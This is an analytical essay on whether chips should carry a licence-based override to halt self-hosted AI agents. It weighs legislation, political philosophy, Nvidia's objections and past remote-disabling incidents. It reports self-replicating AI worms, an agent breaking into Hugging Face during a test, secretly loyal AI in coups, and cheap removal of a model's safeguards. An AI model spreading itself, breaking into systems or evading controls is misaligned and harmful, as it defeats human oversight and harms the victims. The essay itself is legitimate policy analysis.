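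When an agent copies itself, the attacker owns only the first machine, and the rest belong to victims. In the Toronto experiment, there would have been around 20 victims' machines after a week. Warning the victims might not be enough, because the worm can reinfect a machine after its owner cleans it. Even an attacker who wanted to stop the attack couldn't do so by unplugging the original computer.

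### What the law can ask of suppliers

The main proposal for a shutdown power in the U.S. Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days. The department could then order it to take any of these steps, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an emergency order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

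The bill covers a company only if all of these are true:

- Developing the AI system took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company runs the system, or a product that includes it, and offers it to others as a hosted service or something similar.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

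An owner running an agent at home does not offer it to others and earns far less than $500 million from it. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

It might cover the developer of an open-weight model, if the developer also sold access to that model and earned enough from it. But the developer could shut down only its own service, and the downloaded copies would keep running. The department would have to update its definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available, so it could bring in more developers, but they still couldn't shut down models on computers they don't control.

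The bill's definition of an incident also fits a malicious owner poorly. It covers an AI system killing at least 10 people or doing at least $100 million of damage, if its developer or operator did not intend its conduct. It includes a loss of control too, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended. It is unclear whether either part covers an attack that the person running the agent wanted.

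In a television interview in August, Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a model however they like once a company has put it on the internet. He left open the possibility of including them in an alert system later.

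According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. That incident gave the bill its urgency, but it did not involve self-hosting, and the bill might not have covered it because it excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The bill was still in committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

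In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said that the models' developers, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. A switch controlled by the developer would have the same gap as the House bill.

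The federal government has shown that it can act quickly through a supplier. On 12 June, a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Lieu complains that the department had to improvise with a trade rule that left it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. But the order worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic could control, and it would not have worked on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

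A government could still try to stop companies from publishing dangerous models. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI, because control may become impossible once a model has spread. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks such limits would backfire. Most countries can't train advanced models, so they depend on open-weight ones. If rich countries restrict access, Gomes expects users to move to unofficial channels and foreign suppliers, where regulators would see less of what they do. Closed models can also be tampered with. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a closed model's safeguards through its maker's customisation service, using ten training examples and less than 20 cents.

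Gomes would therefore let the models circulate and put the checks in the hardware. A chip could produce a signed record of the work it does and limit the computing power available to any job without such a record. To show that people evade restrictions, Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. The same example points to a weakness in this plan, because people who can smuggle chips can also smuggle ones that have no override.

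The claim that no supplier or host can stop a self-hosted agent is the hardest step in the argument to dispute. Limits on publishing models might reduce the number of dangerous ones in future, but they would not affect those already published.

### Slow measures and destructive ones

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI, list what governments might do in an emergency. Governments could slow the agent's spread by having cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites check that their customers are human. They could protect stock markets and power grids with cut-outs that stop one failure from causing others. They could also trace the agent to the machines it runs on, for example through their internet addresses, and switch those machines off. This would be fairly easy if the agent were in a few data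 centres, but if copies were running on many home computers, Barnett and colleagues think finding them all might be "effectively impossible".

The remaining last resorts are cutting power to parts of the grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or releasing cyber weapons that attack computers everywhere. Barnett and colleagues suggest researching these options but are not sure that any would work.

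In a study published in November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three options for fighting a rogue AI: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems sent to fight the rogue one. He doubted that they would be effective. Governments would hesitate to use the first two. A pulse that destroyed the attacker's computer would also destroy those in nearby hospitals. Shutting down the internet would cut the agent off from its targets, but would leave it running and take away the defenders' means of communication.

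These options are extreme because they are meant for an AI system that has already spread around the world. A criminal with one server is a much smaller problem, and many responses fall between closing an email account and setting off a nuclear weapon in the upper atmosphere. An internet provider can disconnect a customer, a company can isolate part of its network, and the police can seize a computer. The fact that the extreme options are too destructive doesn't show that these ordinary measures are too slow. Later sections consider how well the ordinary measures work.

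To complete this step of the argument, supporters would have to identify attacks that do most of their damage before ordinary measures take effect. The experimental evidence is mixed. Palisade's agent took over three machines in under three hours, before most companies would have noticed. The Toronto worm needed five days to take over half of a small network with no defences, which would give a competent security team plenty of time to respond.

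An agent that causes harm without attacking anyone's network is a harder case. If it helps its owner design a biological weapon on a computer with no internet connection, there is no account to close and no traffic to block. If the chip needed regular licences, the authorizer could in principle still stop the agent by withholding one. But the authorizer would have no reason to do so unless somebody had found out about the plan, and if the police knew about it, they would probably go to the owner directly.

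### From the last option to a working one

Even if every other measure failed, a hardware override might not work. Barnett and colleagues object to ordinary shutdowns on the grounds that an agent is hard to trace, but that objection applies equally to a selective halt. A general halt avoids the problem, which is one reason Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested slowing all AI hardware.

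A selective halt would therefore be most useful when the authorities know which chip is responsible but can't get to it. The chip might be in a country whose police refuse to help, or its owner might be able to hold off a search for several days. A halt might also help when a worm has too many victims to contact one by one, provided the authorizer has a reliable list of their chips. These are real gaps in the other defences, but they support a much narrower claim than that only the chip can stop a rogue agent.

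Neither of the two papers closest to this argument treats the chip as enough on its own. Gomes sets out five threats from open-weight models and matches each with controls in hardware, software, institutions and liability law. No single type of control deals with all five threats. A check in the chip can limit what a machine runs, for instance, but it doesn't make anyone legally responsible for harm.

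Barnett and colleagues, like Ansari, found no working prototype of the hardware mechanisms. They rate controls on consumer hardware as equally unready. They want governments to start the work early because they expect controlling dangerous AI after its release to require much more invasive measures, if it is possible at all.

One of their plans would put the world's AI hardware under close supervision after a disaster. They hope it could exempt home computers, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous work needs very little computing power. Both are becoming more likely. Anyone can now download a model that was close to the frontier a few months ago, and the Toronto worm needed only one GPU for its model. If these trends continue, an override meant to stop self-hosted agents would have to be in millions of computers owned by people who have done nothing wrong.

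## The case against anyone holding the switch

Opponents of the override mostly accept that someone should stop dangerous agents, but they object to creating an office that can also stop everyone else's. The objection gets stronger as people come to depend on their agents.

### What a halt would take away

Halting a hobbyist's agent today is a nuisance, but in a few years halting an agent could do serious harm to a small business. A shopkeeper's agent might by then do the accounts, haggle with suppliers, check contracts and block fraud attempts, many of them made by other people's agents. If the authorizer refused to renew the licence, the shopkeeper would lose income, advice and protection on the same day, while everyone the shop deals with kept their agents. The shopkeeper might not be able to go back to doing the work by hand if suppliers' agents required an answer within seconds.

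At present, an owner who worries about being cut off can self-host. An override would remove that protection. The people with the best reasons to self-host probably include lawyers with confidential files, reporters, opposition parties and firms in countries that fear American sanctions, all of whom somebody powerful might want to cut off.

A selective halt is worse than a general one if misused. Suppose two rival parties each have 100 staff and agents that do the work of another 900 people. A general halt cuts both parties' capacity from 1,000 people to 100 and leaves them level, while a selective halt against one party leaves it with 100 against 1,000. Whoever orders a general halt also loses their own agents, which deters misuse somewhat, but a selective halt does them very little harm.

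In practice, a general halt could become selective if enough groups were exempted. A government would almost certainly exempt its army, its police and the hospitals, each for a good reason, and the halt would then apply only to those without an exemption.

Supporters of the override need a selective halt, because they don't want to stop the world's computers to deal with one criminal. But an authorizer that could use a register of chip owners to find the criminal's chip could also use it to find a newspaper's chips.

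An owner whose chip has stopped could rent a server or pay for a company's model, perhaps within the hour, which would make a mistaken or petty halt bearable. It would help little against a government, which can also pressure the cloud companies.

### Coups

People who want to seize a country illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, and coups have failed because too many soldiers and officials refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group with sole access to AI abilities useful in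 a coup, such as planning and hacking.

One proposed safeguard against a coup is to share powerful AI among several independent parties, so that each can check the others. Self-hosting already helps a little with this, because owners of self-hosted agents don't depend on a single supplier. A selective halt could undo it. Plotters who held the switch would not need better AI than everyone else if they could turn everyone else's off for the few days that a coup takes.

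Long licences would reduce this threat. If licences lasted a month, most chips would still be running when the coup was over, but they would also keep running through most emergencies.

An override could also help stop a coup. For example, if the plotters were a company's executives with their own data centre, a legitimate government could halt their chips. But a government has other ways to shut down a data centre on its own territory, such as cutting the power or sending in the police. Plotters have no other way to disable millions of home computers at once while keeping their own running, so an override would add more to their power than to a lawful government's, at least inside the country.

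Governments that can cut off communications often do. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or exams. India, a democracy, was responsible for 84. Iran's government cut off nearly all internet access on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and most people were offline for weeks. These shutdowns are good evidence that some governments would use an override against their opponents, but weak evidence about how a country with strong courts would use one.

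### The harm of an unused power

Some philosophers in the republican tradition of political philosophy think that a power like this does harm even if nobody ever uses it. Pettit (2024), the tradition's best-known living defender, defines freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* as non-domination, or not being subject to another's will, even a kind one.

Pettit contrasts this with the view of Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a row of open doors and held that a person is free if nobody has shut any of them. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at any time but hasn't. People can still walk through, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. The traditional example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes, who is still a slave despite being better off than one with a cruel master.

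*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other is in a position to make. An authorizer could certainly interfere in everything an owner does through an agent. In one respect, expiring licences are worse than Pettit's doorkeeper. If the doorkeeper falls asleep, the doors stay open, whereas a licensed chip stops unless the authorizer keeps renewing its permission.

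Pettit judges whether people are free in this sense by asking if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A newspaper that needs a new licence every day might soften a story about the authorizer. A count of wrongful halts would not include this harm, because nothing would have been halted.

Critics have long replied that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. On their view, the harm of an unused switch is the chance that someone will misuse it, multiplied by the damage that would follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Pettit's answer is that there is more than one way to reduce the risk, and republicans want to do it by limiting the master's power rather than by making him a better person.

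In practice, both sides would want limits on an authorizer. The critics might accept one that nobody can check if everybody trusts it, but Pettit could not.

### Does a power bound by law dominate?

Pettit thinks a power to interfere is domination only if nothing controls how it is used. The state, for example, has to interfere with people to protect them from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what that control must be. On the procedural account, effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about must reliably constrain the power. On the democratic account, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

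Pettit illustrates the democratic account with the key to a drinks cupboard. Andrea gives Bob her key and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does so on her terms. A public body can also have discretion without dominating anyone, so long as it answers to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. The encyclopedia's example is the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates.

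An authorizer could probably pass the procedural test if it could refuse a licence only on published grounds, with a court's approval and a right of appeal. Pettit's own test is harder to pass, because people who lose from a decision must have reason to think that it may have been "tough luck" rather than the work of officials who are hostile or indifferent to them. That requires laws that restrain officials, ways to challenge those officials in the courts, the media and the streets, and a say in who holds office. For specialist bodies, which would include an authorizer, Pettit prefers accountable appointment to election.

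The argument from domination rules out only an override whose holder can act at will. It also counts against leaving self-hosted agents alone, since someone whose agent can wreck other people's businesses with impunity has a dominating power over those people. Pettit gives the state the job of preventing private domination of this kind.

But a national law could not protect everyone from the authorizer. Chips are sold worldwide, and a shopkeeper in Brazil could not vote for the officials who supervise an American authorizer and might not be able to sue them. The encyclopedia describes a colony that an empire governs lightly but could govern as harshly as it liked. Joseph Priestley made the same complaint for the American colonists in 1769, when he argued that a parliament with the power to make them pay one penny could also take their last.

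Ansari expects the political objection to remote disabling to be harder to overcome than the technical one. Remote disabling would give a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, a power over other countries that many governments would refuse to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of hardware controls often take as a model, works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors remotely.

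Even domestically, a halt might weaken the public control over its authorizer that is supposed to make it acceptable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that independent bodies such as central banks avoid dominating people only to the extent that others can still monitor, contest and override them. The paper is about handing authority to a superintelligent AI, but the condition also applies to an authorizer. If people come to rely on agents to gather evidence, draft appeals and organize protests, a halt would take away their means of contesting it.

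Splitting the switch among several holders may not solve the problem either. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. None of them can interfere alone, but any two can together. Simpson argues that the slave is still not free, because only the masters' goodwill prevents two of them from joining forces.

Simpson rejects Pettit's whole theory, arguing that if citizens are powerful enough to control the state, they are also powerful enough to gang up on any individual, so nobody can ever be free from domination. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this conclusion but agree that protection has to hold whatever the powerful come to want. Pettit later replied, in a footnote to the 2024 paper, that only complaints against the government could win the general support the people need, so they couldn't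 turn their power on one person.

That reply is reasonable for millions of citizens, but it works badly for a shared override, because three officials could easily agree to halt a particular person's chips. To guard against this, the officials would need to be independent of one another, and someone outside the group would need the power to punish them.

### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

The best-known objection to a hardware switch comes from Nvidia, which would probably have to build it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export rules. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology. It also pointed to calls in Congress for trackers in exported chips. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese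 Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that no public evidence supported the accusation.

Nvidia denied it, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post against kill switches in general. He argues that building one into a chip creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security, he says, relies on many layers, so that no one flaw can bring down a system. A mandatory switch would deliberately add a hardware flaw, whereas governments and companies normally rush to fix such flaws, as they did with Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in processors.

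Reber compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. Supporters sometimes point out that people already accept remote locking and wiping on their phones. Reber answers that those features are optional and the phone's owner controls them. Nvidia's later product, Sentry, is consistent with this, since the owner sets its rules.

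The post also lists uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. These uses would matter less if only data-centre AI chips had an override, but stopping self-hosted agents requires wider coverage, so a mistake could affect some of these machines.

Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in this debate. It makes billions of dollars a quarter in China, according to CPO Magazine, and two weeks before the summons the Trump administration had let it resume selling the H20 there. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. Reber was writing to reassure Chinese buyers and to discourage American lawmakers. This is a reason to discount the prediction that a switch would "irreparably harm" American interests, though it doesn't make the argument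 wrong.

China's motives for complaining are mixed too, because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the complaint is still useful evidence of how foreign governments would react to a real override, since the regulator summoned Nvidia over one that Nvidia said didn't exist.

Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half, so investigators would need both. The chip was voluntary, and apart from a few products by AT&T and others, hardly anyone used it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that the government's access was protected by a 16-bit check. A computer could guess among the 65,536 possible values until one passed, which let users encrypt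 their calls without the government being able to listen in. The government dropped the project in 1996.

Blaze's attack is a weaker precedent for Reber's argument than the post suggests. It let users shut the government out, but it didn't let hackers in. This suggests that an override might fail to stop a determined owner, not that strangers would take it over. The lack of buyers is a better precedent, though a compulsory override would not depend on people choosing it.

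There are better examples of outsiders taking over an official means of access. Ball cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American phone networks in an attack reported in 2024. They got in at least partly through a system that the law required for police wiretaps. Another example is Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and whose output many experts believed the agency could predict. Juniper Networks used it in its firewalls. In 2012 intruders changed one number in Juniper's code, which let them predict the output themselves, and the company didn't disclose the breach until 2015.

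### Which of these lessons carry over

In 2015, fifteen computer security experts, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, set out the general case in *Keys Under Doormats*, a response to police demands for access to encrypted messages. They had three main objections. Systems with such access would have to abandon good practices, such as deleting keys after use. They would also be more complex, and therefore more likely to have flaws. And whoever held the keys would be a target for spies and criminals.

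The first objection doesn't apply to an override, which only has to stop a chip, not read anything on it. The second does apply, because thousands of extra circuits would give engineers thousands of chances to make a mistake.

The third, Reber's warning about a gift to hackers, applies much more strongly to an "off" signal than to expiring licences. If chips obey an "off" signal, someone who steals the authorizer's key can shut them all down. In Petrie's design the key signs licences, so a thief could use it to keep chips running but not to stop them. To cause a mass shutdown, an attacker would have to prevent renewals, for instance by knocking the authorizer offline until the licences ran out.

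Destroying the private key would be worse than copying it. The matching public key is wired into the chip, so nobody could replace it. If an attacker or a fire destroyed every copy of the private key, all the chips that relied on it would stop working permanently, unless the manufacturer had built in a spare key. Backup copies would reduce this danger but give thieves more places to steal the key from.

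An enemy could also tamper with the chip before it reached a buyer. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a hostile state, because one change at the design or manufacturing stage would affect a whole production run. Chips without an override are vulnerable to tampering too, but the override circuit would be a convenient place to hide an unauthorized way of stopping the chip.

### Ball's argument against compute controls at home

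Ball, writing about American AI policy in April 2025, thinks export controls on chips have worked reasonably well so far but rejects similar controls at home. Export controls are meant to deny computing power to adversaries, and Ball thinks it would be senseless to deny it to one's own economy. A government could in principle use chips to catch malicious uses of AI, but Ball argues that this would amount to a compulsory security flaw in all frontier AI hardware, or at worst a backdoor for watching everything people compute. It could also push AI use into an underground market.

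Ball was thinking of a mechanism that inspects the chip's work. An override that only checks licences wouldn't need to inspect it, so the objection about surveillance mostly doesn't apply. The objection about security still does, and so does the one about an underground market, since some home users would pay more for an unlocked card.

The power could also grow. Ball recounts how the export controls began as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few products. Within about two years, the Biden administration was trying to regulate the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide, largely because smuggling had undermined the narrower rules. If owners evaded an override, that would create the same pressure to cover more chips and set stricter conditions. According to CPO Magazine, the Chip Security Act as first introduced would have allowed further mechanisms for any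 national security or foreign policy objective that the Commerce Secretary approved.

Ball has a related worry that any central AI regulator would give lobbyists a single body to pressure. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI and have plenty of political influence. An authorizer would be an even better target than an ordinary regulator because it could refuse licences to chips running dangerous agents, and professions would soon press it to count agents that give cheap legal or medical advice as dangerous. Ansari also notes the risks that leading AI companies would bend central control over computing power to their own advantage and that authorities would use it to suppress open-source research.

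### The record of remote disabling

Companies and governments already stop machines remotely, both deliberately and by accident. The cases below cover most of the ways an override on an AI chip could work or fail, though none of them involved such a chip.

| Cause | What stopped | How many | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine (2022) | Farm machinery | 27 machines | Still locked when the press reported it |
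| Sanctions on Nayara Energy, India (2025) | Email and office software | One company | 8 days |
| Dispute over sales of Deye equipment (2024) | Solar inverters | Unknown | No reliable figure |
| Attack on Viasat's network in Europe (2022) | Satellite modems | Tens of thousands | Over a month for some customers |
| Expired Oculus certificate (2018) | Virtual-reality headsets | Every Oculus Rift | About a day |
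| Faulty CrowdStrike update (2024) | Windows computers | 8.5 million | 97% within about six days |

The strongest example in favor of an override comes from Melitopol. CNN reported that Russian troops took machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer there and drove some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, only to find that someone had locked them remotely. The lock disabled only the stolen machines, and it worked across a front line. But the dealer still owned the machines and wanted them locked, whereas nobody else has a claim to a chip that belongs to a malicious owner.

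An even closer parallel from the same war is the list of approved Starlink satellite terminals that Ukraine and SpaceX introduced in February 2026, because Russian troops were using smuggled ones. Terminals that weren't on the list stopped working in Ukraine. This was in effect a licence scheme, and it cut off hostile users who were mixed in with friendly ones. Some Ukrainian units that hadn't registered in time reportedly lost their connections too. However, Starlink terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites, so the company could refuse them service just as an AI company can refuse a hosted agent. The episode is good evidence that a register can work, but it provides little evidence about whether a lock inside a chip would hold.

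Nayara, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services on 22 July 2025, a few days after the European Union sanctioned it, though India had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July. Opponents of an override can cite this as an American company applying European rules to an Indian one, though supporters can point to how quickly the services returned after Nayara went to court. During the outage, Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. The owner of a halted chip couldn't change suppliers so easily, because a new chip would have the same lock.

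A hardware override that could stop particular chips and leave others running would give officials a much narrower option than the export directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but it would also make it easier for them to single people out.

In the Deye case, the owners had done nothing wrong and weren't parties to the dispute. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, had given an American company, Sol-Ark, the right to sell its inverters in the United States. In November 2024, inverters bought through other channels stopped working and displayed a message that they couldn't be used in the United States. Reuters couldn't establish how many had stopped.

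Something similar may have happened in Poland in 2022, when several trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Hackers hired by the workshop found code that locked a train if it spent too long at the sites of Newag's competitors. Newag denied putting it there. These two cases suggest that a manufacturer with a switch may use it to protect its sales, which is a reason not to make a chip company the authorizer.

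The attack on Viasat comes closest to what Reber fears. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the part of the network that Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Thousands of people across Europe lost their internet connections, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems. A licensed chip would be easier to restore, because it would work again as soon as it received a valid licence, assuming the attackers hadn't damaged anything else.

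The Oculus failure is a small version of what could go wrong with Petrie's design. On 7 March 2018, a certificate used to verify the Rift headsets' software expired because the company had accidentally failed to renew it properly, and every Rift in the world stopped working. The fault also blocked normal updates, so owners had to download the repair themselves. Oculus gave them $15 each in store credit. An authorizer that missed a renewal would face much larger compensation claims.

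The security company CrowdStrike also stopped computers by accident, when it sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, banks and hospitals were affected, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Recovery was slow because a crashed computer often couldn't start up to receive the repair and had to be fixed by hand. Recovery from a mistaken override might be faster, since the computer around the halted chip would still work and could fetch a new licence.

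Going by these cases, malfunction is the most likely cause of a large wrongful halt. CrowdStrike's mistake stopped far more machines than all the deliberate acts in the table with known numbers combined. Abuse still matters, because someone who halts an opponent's agents on purpose will try to keep them halted, whereas a company normally tries to repair a malfunction at once.

The record of remote disabling probably makes it look worse than it is, because phone companies and owners lock stolen phones every day and these uses are rarely written about.

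### Would a public switch with several holders be different?

Supporters have a reasonable reply to much of this. Unlike a backdoor, an override needn't be secret. The law could require it openly, manufacturers could publish the design, and outside experts could look for flaws before anyone built it. Several independent bodies could share control, so that no official or thief could use it alone.

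Publishing the design would address the complaint that buyers don't know what is in their chips, and would help engineers find mistakes like the 16-bit check in the Clipper chip. But Clipper's existence was never a secret, and two agencies had to cooperate to use it. The American wiretap system was also set out in public law, and Chinese hackers still broke into it. Openness makes a system easier to check but does much less to protect the people and computers that operate it.

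Sharing control of the switch among several holders would guard against a rogue official, a bribed employee or a leader who wants to silence a critic with a phone call. It would do less if the holders all answer to the same president or all want the same thing.

International control might satisfy countries that would never accept an American switch. Ansari describes two versions. In one, several independent countries would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. In the other, which Petrie and colleagues proposed, a chip could keep running only if all or a majority of a chosen group of governments approved each operating licence. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could stop every chip by refusing to sign, which is the power the scheme was meant to keep from any single country. Nobody has worked out either version in detail. A later section discusses how many holders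 should have to agree.

Neither openness nor shared control would stop the power from growing, because the lawmakers who set the limits could also relax them. They also wouldn't help an owner whose country had no share in controlling the switch. Shared control could even make malfunctions more common. If three bodies must sign every licence, a breakdown at any one of them would stop renewals.

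## The case that other defences remain

Even if nobody could bribe, hack or take over the authorizer, an override would be unnecessary if people could stop dangerous agents in other ways. An agent runs on its owner's machine, but most of the harm it can do passes through something other people control, such as a victim's server, a bank or a laboratory supplier. Those people can block it, so the chip is not the only way to stop a rogue agent.

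This argument doesn't depend on the other defences being perfect. An override would also miss some agents, so its value depends on how much harm it would prevent that the other defences would let through.

### Four routes to harm

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different kinds of incident need different kill switches. The table covers four things people fear a self-hosted agent might do.

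| Route to harm | Who can interrupt it from outside | How fast | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | The victim, internet providers, software makers | Minutes to hours, once someone notices | The victim's own systems may have to go offline |
| Fraud | Banks, phone companies, email providers | Seconds for an automatic block, days to recover money | Honest payments get stuck |
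| Help with a biological weapon | DNA suppliers, police, health agencies | Days to check an order, months to make a vaccine | Legitimate research slows down |
| A program that spreads by itself | Owners of infected machines, internet providers, software makers, police | Hours to months | Networks go down, and officials may alter strangers' computers |

The victim of a break-in can end it by disconnecting the affected computers and cancelling stolen passwords. That takes minutes, although companies typically need days to notice an intruder. Disconnecting computers can also be expensive. When hackers attacked the Co-op, a British supermarket chain, in 2025, it disconnected parts of its network. The hackers told the BBC that this had stopped them from locking its files, but shops ran short of food, and the hackers had already copied the details of 6.5 million members. Jaguar Land Rover shut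 down its systems after an attack later that year and made no cars for about five weeks. Halting the attackers' chips would have spared the company at most part of this shutdown, because it would still have had to check what the attackers had left in its systems.

Fraud depends on moving money, and banks can block a payment or freeze the account that receives it. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team froze $562 million of the $848 million it tried to freeze, or 66%, in about 3,000 cases. But that year Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre that they had lost $16.6 billion, so the frozen money was only about 3% of the total. Most victims probably find out too late for a freeze to work. An override would have the same problem, because nobody looks for the fraudster's computer until a victim complains. A bank can at least question a suspicious payment before it goes out, and since October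 2024 British banks have had up to 72 extra hours to do so.

An agent on a home computer can give advice on biological weapons, but it can't carry out the laboratory work. Its owner has to obtain materials, and many companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. But in a test approved by the FBI and published in 2024, researchers at MIT disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Screening can improve. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team showed that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software, then helped write a fix that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. If the checks fail and someone releases a pathogen, the remaining defences are slow. The first Covid vaccines took 11 months to win approval, faster than any earlier vaccine.

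Defences against self-spreading programs have a mixed record. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. In 2017 WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers, but Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted most of its spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Microsoft had also published a fix two months earlier, which protected everyone who had installed it. So far, worms driven by language models are much slower than Slammer, as the Toronto experiment showed, but they can try a new attack when someone blocks the old one.

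Outside defences seem to work reasonably well against break-ins and fraud, though victims still suffer losses. They look weaker against fast worms and pathogens, but a selective halt would also do little about the Slammer worm or a pathogen that had already been released.

### If you can halt a machine, you can usually find it

A selective halt only works after someone has identified the machine running the agent. By then, investigators can often send the police to seize the machine, or have its power or internet connection cut off, so the override would be one of several options.

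Finding the right chip may be harder than finding the right house. An investigation usually begins with an internet address, which the provider can match to a customer. To identify the customer's chip, the authorizer also needs an up-to-date register of owners. If the owner bought the chip second-hand for cash, the police might find the house without learning the device ID.

Supporters can reply that an override could act faster than the police, work in countries that refuse to help, and stop thousands of machines at once.

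**Speed.** Suppose that ordinary measures take a time *s* to stop an identified machine. If a licence lasts for a time T at full load and meters operations, a chip at a fraction *u* of full speed runs for another T/(2*u*) on average after a refusal. The override is faster on average only if

T < 2*us*

If the police need 24 hours to get a warrant and reach the house, the licence for a busy chip has to last less than two days for the override to act first. For a chip at a quarter of full load, the limit is 12 hours. An internet provider that can cut the line in an hour would be faster than any licence longer than two hours, even on a busy chip, and Petrie proposes licences of half a day to a month. Disconnection is less final than a halt because the owner can switch to a mobile connection, but a halt isn't final either if the owner can rent a server.

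Seizure also gives the police the agent's files, its account details and perhaps evidence of who else is involved. A halt leaves all of this with the owner and warns them that someone is investigating. The speed argument is therefore weak unless licences expire very quickly or the police are very slow.

The override's reach across borders is a better argument for it, because a chip that needs licences from abroad will stop when they are withheld, whatever the local police think. However, a country that won't arrest the owner probably won't reveal who the owner is either. Foreign investigators would then have an internet address but no way to match it to a chip. An intelligence agency might hack into the computer and read the device ID, but by then it could probably stop the agent without the override. The override would be most useful if the agency could read the files but couldn't keep the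 agent from restarting, or if an informant supplied the ID.

Such a country would also have good reason to avoid chips with a foreign override. China objected to a suspected switch in Nvidia's chips even though Nvidia said there wasn't one, which suggests that a real one would meet similar resistance.

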